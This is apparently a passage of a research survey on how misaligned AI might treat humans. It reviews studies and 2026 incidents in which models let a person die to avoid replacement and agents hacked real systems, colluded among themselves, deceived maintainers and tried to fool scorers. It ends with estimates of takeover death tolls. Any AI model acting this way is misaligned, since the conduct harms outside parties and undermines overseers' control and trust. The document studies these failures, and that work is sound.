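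Tice and colleagues then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor must choose whether to give it the developers' goals or secretly give it the AI's own. The researchers had invented documents for the situations from articles, but not for those from textbooks.

| What the model read | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
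|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Tice and colleagues call this evidence that models fulfil the expectations about AI in their training text, but the evidence is stronger for good behaviour than for bad. The model trained on text about badly behaved AIs chose the misaligned option no more often than guessing would, which is half the time with two options. Stories about well-behaved AIs had a much clearer effect, and it extended to the textbook situations, which the stories did not cover.

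The effect also lasted after all the models went through the same further training to make them helpful and safe. With a prompt that asked for good behaviour, the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, against 34 percent for the model pretrained on ordinary text. Adding the stories only in the last 1 percent of pretraining worked almost as well as using them throughout. The model pretrained on text about badly behaved AIs was also better behaved after the further training than the one pretrained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned more about bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it.

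These results support the claim that text can give a model dispositions that persist through later training. They also bear out the worry that a model learns how AIs in particular are expected to behave, and doesn't just absorb the average kindness of the people who wrote its text.

The experiment is limited because its models were far too small to carry out a plan, and the researchers had the resources for only one training run of each kind. They also did not use reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which Byrnes expects to make models ruthless. They did find that good stories don't protect a model from becoming broadly misaligned after narrow harmful training.

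### How far narrow training spreads

Betley and colleagues discovered this effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment, in 2025. They found it in GPT-4o, in the insecure-code experiment that the persona selection model helps to explain. The effect matters for human survival because it can make a model hostile to people rather than merely indifferent to them.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report the largest check so far. They point out that the best-known figure, a misaligned answer rate of about 20 percent, came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues chose after seeing the answers, because they found those answers interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6 percent.

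To get a fairer measure, Schreiber and Goldstein wrote 240 unfinished sentences and had another AI score the models' completions. One sentence began with a person describing what they would do to someone who betrayed them. One version of a model, trained on secure code, wrote about ending the friendship, while another version, trained on insecure code, wrote about tracking the traitor down and making them beg for their life at gunpoint.

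The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models showed it in both training runs, and three more showed it in one. The two consistent models were among the largest, each with over 200 billion parameters. Models that had behaved best beforehand tended to worsen most. Schreiber and Goldstein interpret this as damage to the models' existing good behaviour, though they grant that such models may just be more sensitive to any further training.

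Some other kinds of harmful training data cause broad misalignment more easily than insecure code does. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all became broadly misaligned after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for extreme sports. Schreiber and Goldstein cite one mid-sized Qwen model that gave misaligned answers about 42 percent of the time after training on bad medical advice, but never after training on insecure code. That difference makes sense if training selects a type of character, since giving a patient dangerous advice is stronger evidence of malice than leaving a security flaw in a program.

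Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, add that the damage varies from question to question. The model's internal activity before the harmful training partly predicted where the damage would appear. So the training seems, at least partly, to bring out tendencies the model already had.

Schreiber and Goldstein are optimistic that developers can avoid the problem. Most models learned to write insecure code before they became hostile. In five of the seven training runs that went wrong, stopping early kept at least 90 percent of the new skill with no detectable misalignment. But developers can only stop at the right moment if they check for the right problem, and the checks here cover hostility that shows up in a short text.

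Few developers would deliberately train a model on insecure code, but many accidentally reward cheating. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that a model which learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to hide its aims and sabotage safety work. Tice and colleagues describe this as emergent misalignment in a realistic training setting. The researchers had made sure the model knew about the cheats, so the experiment is better evidence of what happens once a model cheats than of how often models would start cheating. Telling the model that cheating was acceptable in those tasks largely stopped the wider misbehaviour, as it did with insecure code. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also concludes that such cheating tends to generalise.

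These results support the view that traits tend to change together, so reinforcement learning could erode a weak concern for people even if the training tasks never involve it. The experiments mostly involved harmful changes, so they are weaker evidence that rewarding honest work would strengthen that concern.

### What passes to a successor

Any AIs that take over will probably have been trained partly on data written by earlier models. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass on a trait to another model through data that seem unrelated to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure. The researcher gives a "teacher" model a trait, for example by telling it that it loves cats, and has it continue sequences of numbers. A "student" model trains on the teacher's numbers. It then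 names cats as its favourite animal more often than it did before training.

Schreiber and Goldstein note that misalignment can also pass from a teacher model to its student. A developer might therefore pass on a teacher's hostility even after deleting every hostile sentence from the data. A humane teacher could also pass on its concern for people without writing about them. The effect appears most reliably when teacher and student come from the same original model, so a successor pretrained from scratch would be less likely to pick up either trait this way.

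Later work shows that the effect is fragile but can appear in a wide range of settings. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher paraphrased ordinary text instead of writing numbers, and only two of five traits passed strongly to the student in the one small model tested. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original network unchanged. If that is right, a successor that goes through full training may be at less risk. But *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) found that a trait can pass to a student even if the teacher only scores the student's answers, which happened in 17 of the 48 combinations tested. AI judges already do much of the scoring in training, so a judge's values could pass to the models it grades.

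*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a teacher model with one trait can make a student more likely to show a different one. If models train their successors over many generations, their values could therefore drift without any model intending it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces subliminal learning to a single direction in the network's internal activity, and finds that removing that direction from the student removes nearly all of the effect. This may offer a way to control the transfer, but someone would have to know which trait to look for, and the trait in these experiments was often just a fondness for some animal.

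AIs may also learn to fix faults in their successors on purpose. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten common faults to train out of small models, including deception, flattery and power seeking. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and saw the score before trying again. For all ten faults, the best method also reduced the fault on a test the agents had never seen.

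For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each spent up to eight hours on a proposal. Their proposals covered seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human proposal on all seven. The comparison favored the agents, because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the researchers could not revise their proposals.

In a smaller experiment more relevant to succession, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 repair a slightly more capable model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of its safety training. After about 60 hours, and with only 2,400 training examples, the repaired model scored 65 percent on an automated audit, compared with 72 percent for the released version, which had all of Anthropic's training.

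Salib expects AIs to learn how to align their successors only after they can improve themselves, but this result suggests that the easier part of this work may come earlier. Every fault on the list already had a good test, whereas no benchmark measures whether a model would let people live once it had no use for them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that AIs researching such hard-to-check questions could make errors that neither they nor humans notice, leaving everyone confident in a successor that is not safe. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the repairs would last through heavy reinforcement learning, and they caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Mostly the agents resubmitted the same model hoping for a lucky score, but in a few cases they disguised a forbidden method to get it past the reviewer.

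### Simulated choices and real power

Some experiments let a model decide whether a person dies. The best known is in *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., Anthropic, 2025). The model worked for a fictional company and learned that an executive planned to replace it. The executive then became trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the automatic call to emergency services, though its instructions allowed this only for false alarms. Most of the models tested were willing to cancel the call and let him die.

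Lynch and colleagues considered their setup extremely contrived. It gave the model a motive, an opportunity and few other ways to act, as a crime story does, so the model may simply have continued the text the way such a story usually goes. But the models may also have behaved better when they suspected a test. In a related scenario, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail much more often when it wrote that the situation seemed real.

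Other simulations give very different results for different models. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) set an AI's survival against harm to humans and counted the model's transgressions. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged about 25 per run and Claude 3.5 Haiku 0.3, while the small Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B committed none. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), where agents that ran out of energy would die, GPT-4o attacked another agent in 83 percent of trials. The rate fell to 17 percent when the prompt called the situation a game. These percentages are consistent with only six trials per prompt, so the exact numbers mean little, and the victims were other AI agents, not humans. Still, if calling the situation a game can change the model's behavior this much, it is hard to say which prompt shows how it would really act.

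These scenarios are also weak evidence of how an AI would treat humans after taking control, because in each of them the AI is under threat and gains something from the harm. People have often done worse things in war than they would in peace, and a model that lets an executive die to avoid replacement might likewise leave humanity alone once nobody could replace it.

Researchers could describe to a model a future in which it has the power to decide whether humans live, and ask it to choose. A current assistant would very probably choose to let people live. This answer would be weak evidence, because an AI that cared about people and one that only knew what to say would both give it. The model would also be answering as an assistant that has never held power, about a decision with no consequences. By the time an AI faced the real decision, it might have been retrained many times and might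 have reasons for killing people that no one has yet thought of.

Even a valid test can miss rare behaviour. If a model spares humanity in all of 1,000 simulated takeovers, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, at a 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, about 3,000 out of a million copies choosing independently would choose to kill.

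## What AI agents have done in real systems

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents taking tests of hacking ability attacked computer systems that belonged to real companies and people. The agents did not always know that their targets were real. Reports on the attacks quote some of the reasoning that the agents wrote as they worked, which gives some idea of their goals and how much weight they gave to people.

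The largest attack was on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tests in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages, and about 700 later joined the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied about 1,300 transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. About 95 percent of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

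Later that month, during tests at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agent looked up the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. A maintainer spotted the malicious code and rejected it, and AISI found no resulting harm.

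The attack on Hugging Face led Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, the earliest in April, in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations while looking for a flag. The prompt described the models' environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet.

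### What the agents were after

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a passing score. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of its programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had one of these impossible tasks. Within hours of setting up their message board, they worked out how to compute the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail anyone who hadn't used the intended flaw. OpenAI had set up no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flag. Instead they spent days trying to fool the check they imagined, and they broke into Hugging Face largely to learn how the scorer worked.

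Wijk and colleagues had an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives. Ninety-seven wanted access to the scorer or information about it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 wanted to help their peers. No listed motive was a wish to harm anyone. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues warn that it may have described the agents too charitably.

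The other two reports also found agents fixed on their tasks. AISI concluded that Mythos 5 deceived people to solve its challenge, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone. Anthropic saw no evidence that any of its models was pursuing a goal of its own. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior".

This is mildly reassuring for people who worry that AIs have learned resentment from human characters. It doesn't address Soares's or Byrnes's concerns, because the AIs they fear don't hate anyone either.

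### What the agents knew

The agents that attacked Hugging Face often knew they had no permission. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope of its task, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues checked a sample of transcripts and found no agent that had concluded the hacking was an intended part of the test.

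Anthropic's three models knew less, and they reacted differently as signs accumulated that the systems were real. Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company whose name happened to match a real company's website. It attacked the real company in four runs, taking passwords and other credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it eventually wrote that the system was real, but this never made it stop. Anthropic says the model assumed the real company was part of the challenge, but describes that reasoning in only two of the four runs.

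Mythos 5 planned to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Early on, it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then persuaded itself that the internet it could see was fake, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. It needed an email address to open an account, and it thought it needed a phone number to get the email address, so it tried several ways of getting money to buy a phone number. The package ran on 15 real systems before PyPI removed it. Anthropic thinks a person who had to do all this would probably have realised that the registry was real.

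The third, an unreleased research model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then noticed that the machine belonged to a cloud account unconnected to the exercise, concluded that the company was real, and stopped.

AISI can't yet say when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and describes the evidence as mixed. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But agents sometimes targeted outsiders even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

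### How people figured in the agents' decisions

Concern for people outside the test rarely affected what the Hugging Face agents did. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that thought of warning a human about the hacking, but none did. Some wrote that reporting it was not their task, and others saw no easy way to report it and did not look for one. Some took their concerns to the message board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

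A few agents held back. One decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another had enough access to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but left them running because of the "huge ethical risks", though it kept using stolen credentials. A third found a way to send email from a hacked machine and considered asking a researcher for access to a private dataset. It asked the board first, and dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be social engineering.

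In most of these cases, the agents gave up little by holding back. Deleting Hugging Face's machines would not have helped them pass ExploitGym, and they had other ways to look for data. Anthropic's research model gave up more when it abandoned a target it had already broken into. Its behavior is better evidence of concern for outsiders, but this was a single run, and the model had already done some damage before it stopped.

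The agents made much larger sacrifices for each other. Some volunteered to run experiments on the scorer that were likely to crash them or make them fail their own tasks, so that the others could learn from the results. One agent with a large budget left hesitated to end its run early for such a test. Other agents urged it to go ahead, and it agreed after reasoning that its own chances of success might already be close to zero.

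So these agents could act on something like Christiano's kindness, even at some loss to themselves. But the agents they helped were mostly copies of the same model, and they may have helped because OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in certain cases. The episode makes Habryka's worry about substitutes concrete. An AI could learn to care about others and still find that other AIs fit its idea of "others" better than people do. The episode also bears on Millidge's hope that coalitions of AIs will keep any one of them in check. The agents formed a coalition within hours, with shared rules and eventually signed messages to prevent impersonation, but it gave humans no say.

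### How often agents held back

Most test runs contained no unsanctioned action.

| Group | Number | Crossed the line | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs in AISI's tests | 122 | 10 | 92% |
| Mythos 5 in those tests | 43 | 9 | 79% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in those tests | 35 | 1 | 97% |
| Claude runs that Anthropic reviewed | 141,006 | 6 | 99.996% |
| Agents on the message board before the Hugging Face attack | 533 | over 90% | under 10% |

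The last column includes agents that considered crossing the line and decided against it, but also agents that never had a reason or a chance to, such as those that solved their challenge as intended or never discovered that they could reach the internet. The second group probably accounts for most of Anthropic's 141,006 runs. AISI's runs also influenced each other, because one agent left accounts and instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub that later agents found and used.

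The Hugging Face figure is by far the worst, and it comes closest to measuring refusal because those agents had both a motive and an opportunity. They aren't a fair sample of AI agents either, because many of those on the board had gone looking for a way to cheat, and they joined the attack when others there were already taking part.

Developers' own tests give a more favourable picture. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, published with the model in September, OpenAI reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. Some of the evidence comes from a simulation that used more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. But Transformer, a news site about AI, points out that Astra is remarkably aware of being tested and can alter its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information, so it may have behaved well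 partly because it knew it was being tested. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* also reports that in AISI's simulations, Astra was more likely than Sol to attack outsiders' software without permission. Both results could be right, since ordinary coding work gives a model much less reason to overstep than a hacking challenge does.

On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that, in OpenAI's own tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

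None of these reasons involves a willingness to hurt people, but they are still relevant. Jain also said the model had become less "lazy" when tasks got hard, and according to Mint, OpenAI had to choose between making it more persistent and making sure it didn't do unsafe or unauthorised things. If that trade-off is general, the training that makes agents useful also makes them more likely to cross other people's boundaries.

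In Anthropic's three incidents, only the newest model stopped when it realised its target was real. Anthropic sees this as a hopeful pattern but cautions that three cases are too few to establish a trend. OpenAI's experience with GPT-6.1 Astra is a reason to doubt that newer models will reliably be more restrained.

### Indifference or mistake

These events may show that training on tasks has already overridden the humane persona, so that the assistant talks as if it cared about people but deceives them and breaks into their systems when a score is at stake. Alternatively, the agents may have been mistaken about what was real or permitted and had no ill will towards anyone. Anthropic leans towards the second explanation for its own incidents, which it considers closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment.

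The second reading is right that the Hugging Face agents bore no ill will, but many of them were not mistaken about permission. For those agents, the first reading is better, although "overridden" is a little strong. Ethical concerns came up in their reasoning and occasionally changed what an agent did, but the agents usually put the task first. The excuse that peers were doing it is also very human, and a persona learned from people could have picked up the habit of going along with a crowd. The attack therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning had replaced the persona with something alien.

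Anthropic's incidents fit the second reading better, but Mythos 5's behaviour complicates that reading. The model identified the right moral rule, then found a reason why the rule did not apply, which let it finish the task. If training rewards success, it may also reinforce such convenient beliefs, much as rewarding cheating encouraged other bad behaviour in the laboratory experiments. A model could then sincerely oppose hurting real people but hurt them anyway because it had learned to doubt that they were real.

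An experiment could help show whether models attack real systems by mistake or because they are indifferent to the harm. Researchers could give a model the same hard task many times and vary how plainly they tell it that a system is real and off limits. If the attacks were mistakes, they should nearly stop when the model is told this clearly. Researchers could also vary the harm, from a stolen password to a risk of injury. A model that cares about people should become less willing to attack as the harm grows, even if nobody could catch it. To find out whether task training is responsible, researchers would need to repeat the experiment on versions of the model from before and after that training.

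If a model recognised tests, its results would be hard to interpret, and outsiders usually lack the access they would need to investigate. Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had deactivated it, and their agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

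Even a clear answer would not settle what an AI would do after a takeover. The agents in these incidents had a limited budget and were trying to get a score that someone else controlled, and breaking in looked like their best chance of getting it. Suppose passing the test is worth 1 to an agent, and breaking into a company raises its chance of passing by ten percentage points. The agent will break in unless its concern for the company's people counts for more than 0.1. An agent whose concern counts for one billionth will therefore break in, just as an agent with no concern would.

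After a takeover, those two agents could behave very differently. If sparing people meant only a month's delay, a concern of one billionth for their lives would be enough to save them, while the agent with no concern would let them die. It is also hard to extrapolate from the harms these agents did to killing, because someone who steals passwords may still be horrified by murder, and none of these agents had to choose whether anyone lived. The restraint is equally hard to extrapolate, because the agent that left Hugging Face's machines running did so while people could still switch it off.

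## Estimates of how many people would die

Several people have estimated how many humans would die if misaligned AI took over. Their estimates are judgements, because no takeover has happened to check them against. They are still useful, because anyone who makes one has to say which steps matter and how likely each is.

### How Greenblatt builds his estimate

In his notes for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that an AI takeover would kill about 50 percent of people now living, in expectation, and gives extinction about a 25 percent chance. The 50 percent figure is an average over possible outcomes, so an even chance that everyone dies would count the same as a certainty that half do. He describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative.

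He considers three causes of death. For industrial growth, he starts with an 85 percent chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they care or because someone else would reward them for it. He then allows a 20 percent chance that a small motive isn't enough. The AIs might be impatient or racing each other, or they might never act on the motive, since people and organisations are bad at carrying out small priorities that take few resources. The chance that a motive exists and is enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.80, or roughly 70 percent.

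The outlook is slightly more hopeful because there is perhaps a 30 percent chance that the motive is large, which would overcome most of the obstacles, and because some AIs may not want rapid growth at all. Greenblatt estimates a 25 percent chance that industry kills a high fraction of people, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone. The expected death toll from industry is about 30 percent of people.

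The second cause is the takeover itself. If industry doesn't cause extinction, he expects the struggle for power to kill about 25 percent of people, with a 5 percent chance of extinction. These figures include deaths from failed takeover attempts by other AIs, and killings by an AI that has won but still feels threatened. The third cause is an AI that actively wants to kill people or change them beyond recognition. He gives this an 8 percent chance of killing many people and a 4 percent chance of killing everyone. Humans feature so heavily in training that an AI could acquire odd preferences about them, but he thinks most AIs would drop such a specific preference on reflection.

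If the three causes are independent, the chance of extinction is

1 − (0.85 × 0.95 × 0.96) ≈ 0.22,

which he rounds up to 25 percent. He expects about 35 percent of people to die in the other 75 percent of cases, so total expected deaths are 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half.

The 85 percent depends more on trade than on kindness. In the discussion under the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt gave a 35 percent chance that AIs would care enough, for their own reasons, to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive. He gave a 75 percent chance that trade with aliens or other distant parties would lead them to spend that much, provided that the AIs respond to such offers and nobody offers more for something else. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.65 × 0.25, or 84 percent. Without trade, the chance that AIs have a motive to keep people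 alive and that it is enough falls from about 70 percent to 28 percent. Someone who doubts that distant parties would trade for human survival should be much more pessimistic than Greenblatt, even if they agree with him about what AIs will value.

Greenblatt had also become more pessimistic by then. He raised the chance that industry kills more than half of humanity to 35 percent, and put the chance of something effectively like extinction at 25 percent. If that second figure is for industry alone, as seems likely, his other numbers imply about a 32 percent chance of extinction overall. He had earlier moved the other way under *But why would the AI kill us?*, lowering his estimate of the chance that an AI which took over would kill more than 99 percent of people from 50 percent to 20 percent. One reader of the notes never knew how seriously to take such percentages, and wondered whether we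 know too little to give a number.

### Levin's two extremes

In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects either few deaths or almost total extinction. He gives a 29 percent chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, an 8 percent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 percent of people, and a 63 percent chance that it kills fewer than 1 percent. These figures cover futures both with and without an AI takeover. If there is a takeover, he expects about 89 percent of people to die.

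Levin doesn't show how he gets from the first set of figures to the second. If the middle outcomes kill half of humanity on average, expected deaths come to 29 + 4 = 33 percent. That is 89 percent of 37, the sum of 29 and 8, so he seems to assume that whenever superintelligence kills very few people, it has not taken over. That leaves out the possibility that an AI takes over and spares nearly everyone. If such cases made up 10 of the 63 percentage points he gives to very few deaths, expected deaths given takeover would fall to 70 percent. If they made up 29 points, the figure would fall to 50 percent, the same as Greenblatt's.

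Levin's first reason for expecting extremes is that people probably wouldn't die passively as industry expanded. If they saw that the oceans were about to boil, they would resist desperately, and would either defeat the AI or give it a reason to exterminate them. For billions to die while the rest survived, the AI would have to care enough to disarm people without killing them, but not enough to avoid killing billions by accident.

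He adds that societies under attack tend to hold out until their defences fail, then collapse. Hospitals keep pandemic deaths down until they are full, and an army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses. He also compares a takeover to an airliner accident. Most accidents kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Few kill around half the passengers, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles would have that result. Similarly, he thinks few combinations of power and intentions would lead an AI to kill about half of humanity, since a superintelligence could soon have the means to kill everyone many times over.

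The airliner comparison leaves out the AI's ability to stop. Conquerors have often stopped killing once their enemies surrendered, and an AI that cared slightly about people could stop after killing a third of them. Pandemics don't always go to extremes either. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europeans. Levin's argument is stronger for an AI with no concern for people, because it would have no reason to stop.

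His last reason is that AIs may not be rational. He says that AIs that defy people today have usually lapsed into a hallucinating, psychotic or malicious persona. A future AI might respond to a disturbing physics result by trying to kill everyone, even at great risk to itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit this description only partly. Many acted on a false belief about the scorer, but none seemed to want to hurt anyone. Still, even if sparing people would require very little of an AI, that protects them only if the AI takes it into account.

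### Other estimates

In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano also gave a figure of about 50 percent, but his was the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths. The expected death toll would then be only about 12 percent of humanity if "billions" means 2 billion, but about 50 percent if it means nearly everyone. He thought an AI would be less likely to kill people out of pure indifference than because of conflict or some unusual preference, such as wanting to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre.

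Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. Soares thought every plausible future for humanity involved something he would call death, so part of his disagreement with Greenblatt is about what counts as dying. But he also thought it unlikely that people would live on in the solar system with limited technology, an outcome both men would call survival.

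*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* calls a comfortable but powerless life for humans "a likely outcome" if development continues on its present course and soon produces artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the essay defines as AI that can keep developing technology without human help. It gives no percentage and says extinction during the transition remains a risk. By contrast, TheZvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks humans probably wouldn't survive long after gradually handing over control, even if each AI were aligned with its developer and user.

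*Quick polls on AGI doom*, an informal survey at the end of 2025, asked members of the Effective Altruism Forum what would happen if someone develops AGI. The median estimates were a 15 percent chance of a mass loss of life and a 15 percent chance of disempowerment without one. Only 12 people answered the question about mass deaths. Of the 21 who defined "doom", about 80 percent did not include disempowerment. *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)* points out that Bostrom's definition of existential risk does include it, so someone can call doom unlikely while expecting humanity to lose almost its entire future.

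An earlier attempt started from historical frequencies, as Freitas-Groff did in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023). He looked at how often comparable events had ended badly, including the arrival of newly intelligent species, the spread of threatening inventions and the sale of defective products. No invention has yet caused human extinction, so he used a statistical rule that gives a small probability even to something that has never happened. With a Beta(½, ½) prior and no extinctions among n inventions, the estimated chance for the next one is

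0.5/(n + 1).

The estimate depends heavily on how many inventions one counts as threatening. A list of 7 gives about 6 percent and a list of 81 gives about 0.6 percent, which is roughly the range he reports for inventions.

Across all his comparisons, his estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He also estimated that AI would control between 5 and 60 percent of humanity's current resources. Loss of control therefore looked considerably more likely than extinction. But dividing the extinction figure by the resource figure doesn't give the chance of extinction after a takeover, because the resource figure is mostly a share of resources, not a probability.

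| Source | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt for Redwood Research | AI takeover | About 50% of people die in expectation; 25% chance of extinction |
| Levin | AI takeover | About 89% of people die in expectation |
| Levin | Superintelligence, with or without takeover | 29% chance of extinction or a tiny remnant; 8% that 1–99% of people die; 63% that fewer than 1% die |
| Christiano | AI takeover | About 50% chance of billions of deaths |
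| Yudkowsky and Soares | Superintelligence built with methods like today's | Near-certain death for everyone |
| *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* | AGI arrives soon on the present course | Comfortable survival without power is likely; no percentage |
| TheZvi | People gradually hand control to AIs | Long survival is unlikely; no percentage |
| *Quick polls on AGI doom* | Someone develops AGI | Median 15% chance of mass deaths |
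| Freitas-Groff | By 2070, with no takeover assumed | Between 0.01% and 17% chance of extinction |

### The premises behind the differences

The chance of extinction depends heavily on how violent the takeover is. Greenblatt estimates a 5 percent chance that the struggle itself would cause extinction. Raising that to 50 percent would raise his overall chance of extinction to about 59 percent. One commenter on the Redwood Research notes argued that an AI only slightly smarter than humanity could make the rest of its plan much simpler by releasing a deadly virus once it had enough robots.

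Greenblatt replied that human coups kill surprisingly few people, and that an AI could build up power slowly without provoking people by killing them. Others objected that coup leaders want a population to rule, while an AI wouldn't need one. This objection is strong once robots can do all the work, but until then the AI would depend on people. The first commenter also noted that an AI is most able to spare people if it quickly becomes too powerful for people to threaten, and Greenblatt thinks such a sudden rise is relatively unlikely.

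A violent takeover could still leave most people alive. Another commenter suggested that an AI might start a nuclear war because people are more vulnerable to it than machines are. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear exchange would kill fewer than a quarter of people, and the commenter largely accepted this.

The speed of industrial growth matters because an AI that is impatient or in a race may be unwilling to wait even a month. Christiano ranks conflict between AIs first among the dangers, whereas Greenblatt counts it among obstacles to which he gives a combined 20 percent chance. If that chance were 50 percent, the chance that a small motive exists and is enough would fall from about 70 percent to 43 percent. Greenblatt's partial answer to the concern about impatience is that an impatient AI has less reason to take over, since much of what it wants would lose its value before it won,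 and would be more willing to make a deal with people.

The widest disagreement is about whether AIs would care even slightly about people. One reader of the notes gave a 10 to 15 percent chance that AIs would have any motive to spare people, and a 1 percent chance that they would get one from training. By that reader's figures, the chance that AIs would have a motive strong enough to spare people is about 10 percent. The reader argued that if developers knew how to make an AI really care about people, they would probably have prevented the takeover as well. This argument is good if real concern for people requires successful alignment, but weak if AIs pick up a slight concern from human text without anyone intending it, as Greenblatt expects.

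Some of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "slight caring." Greenblatt means that an AI would give up between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, however many it had. Many people who expect AIs to be mildly fond of humans could therefore still reject his 85 percent estimate.

### Whether the number should change anyone's decisions

Greenblatt thinks moderate disagreements about these figures should change few decisions. A takeover that killed 25 percent of people would still disempower the rest and probably make the future much worse, so the reasons to prevent it would remain. Levin agrees, and Christiano considered the probability of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it was 10, 50 or 90 percent.

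A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. The commenter argued that if death is not nearly certain, telling people to expect it could frighten them into supporting a cause they would otherwise give less weight. The commenter compared this to climate activists falsely claiming that missing an emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares denied that he was misleading anyone, and guessed that people who say they care mainly about themselves and their loved ones would realise on reflection that they were mistaken.

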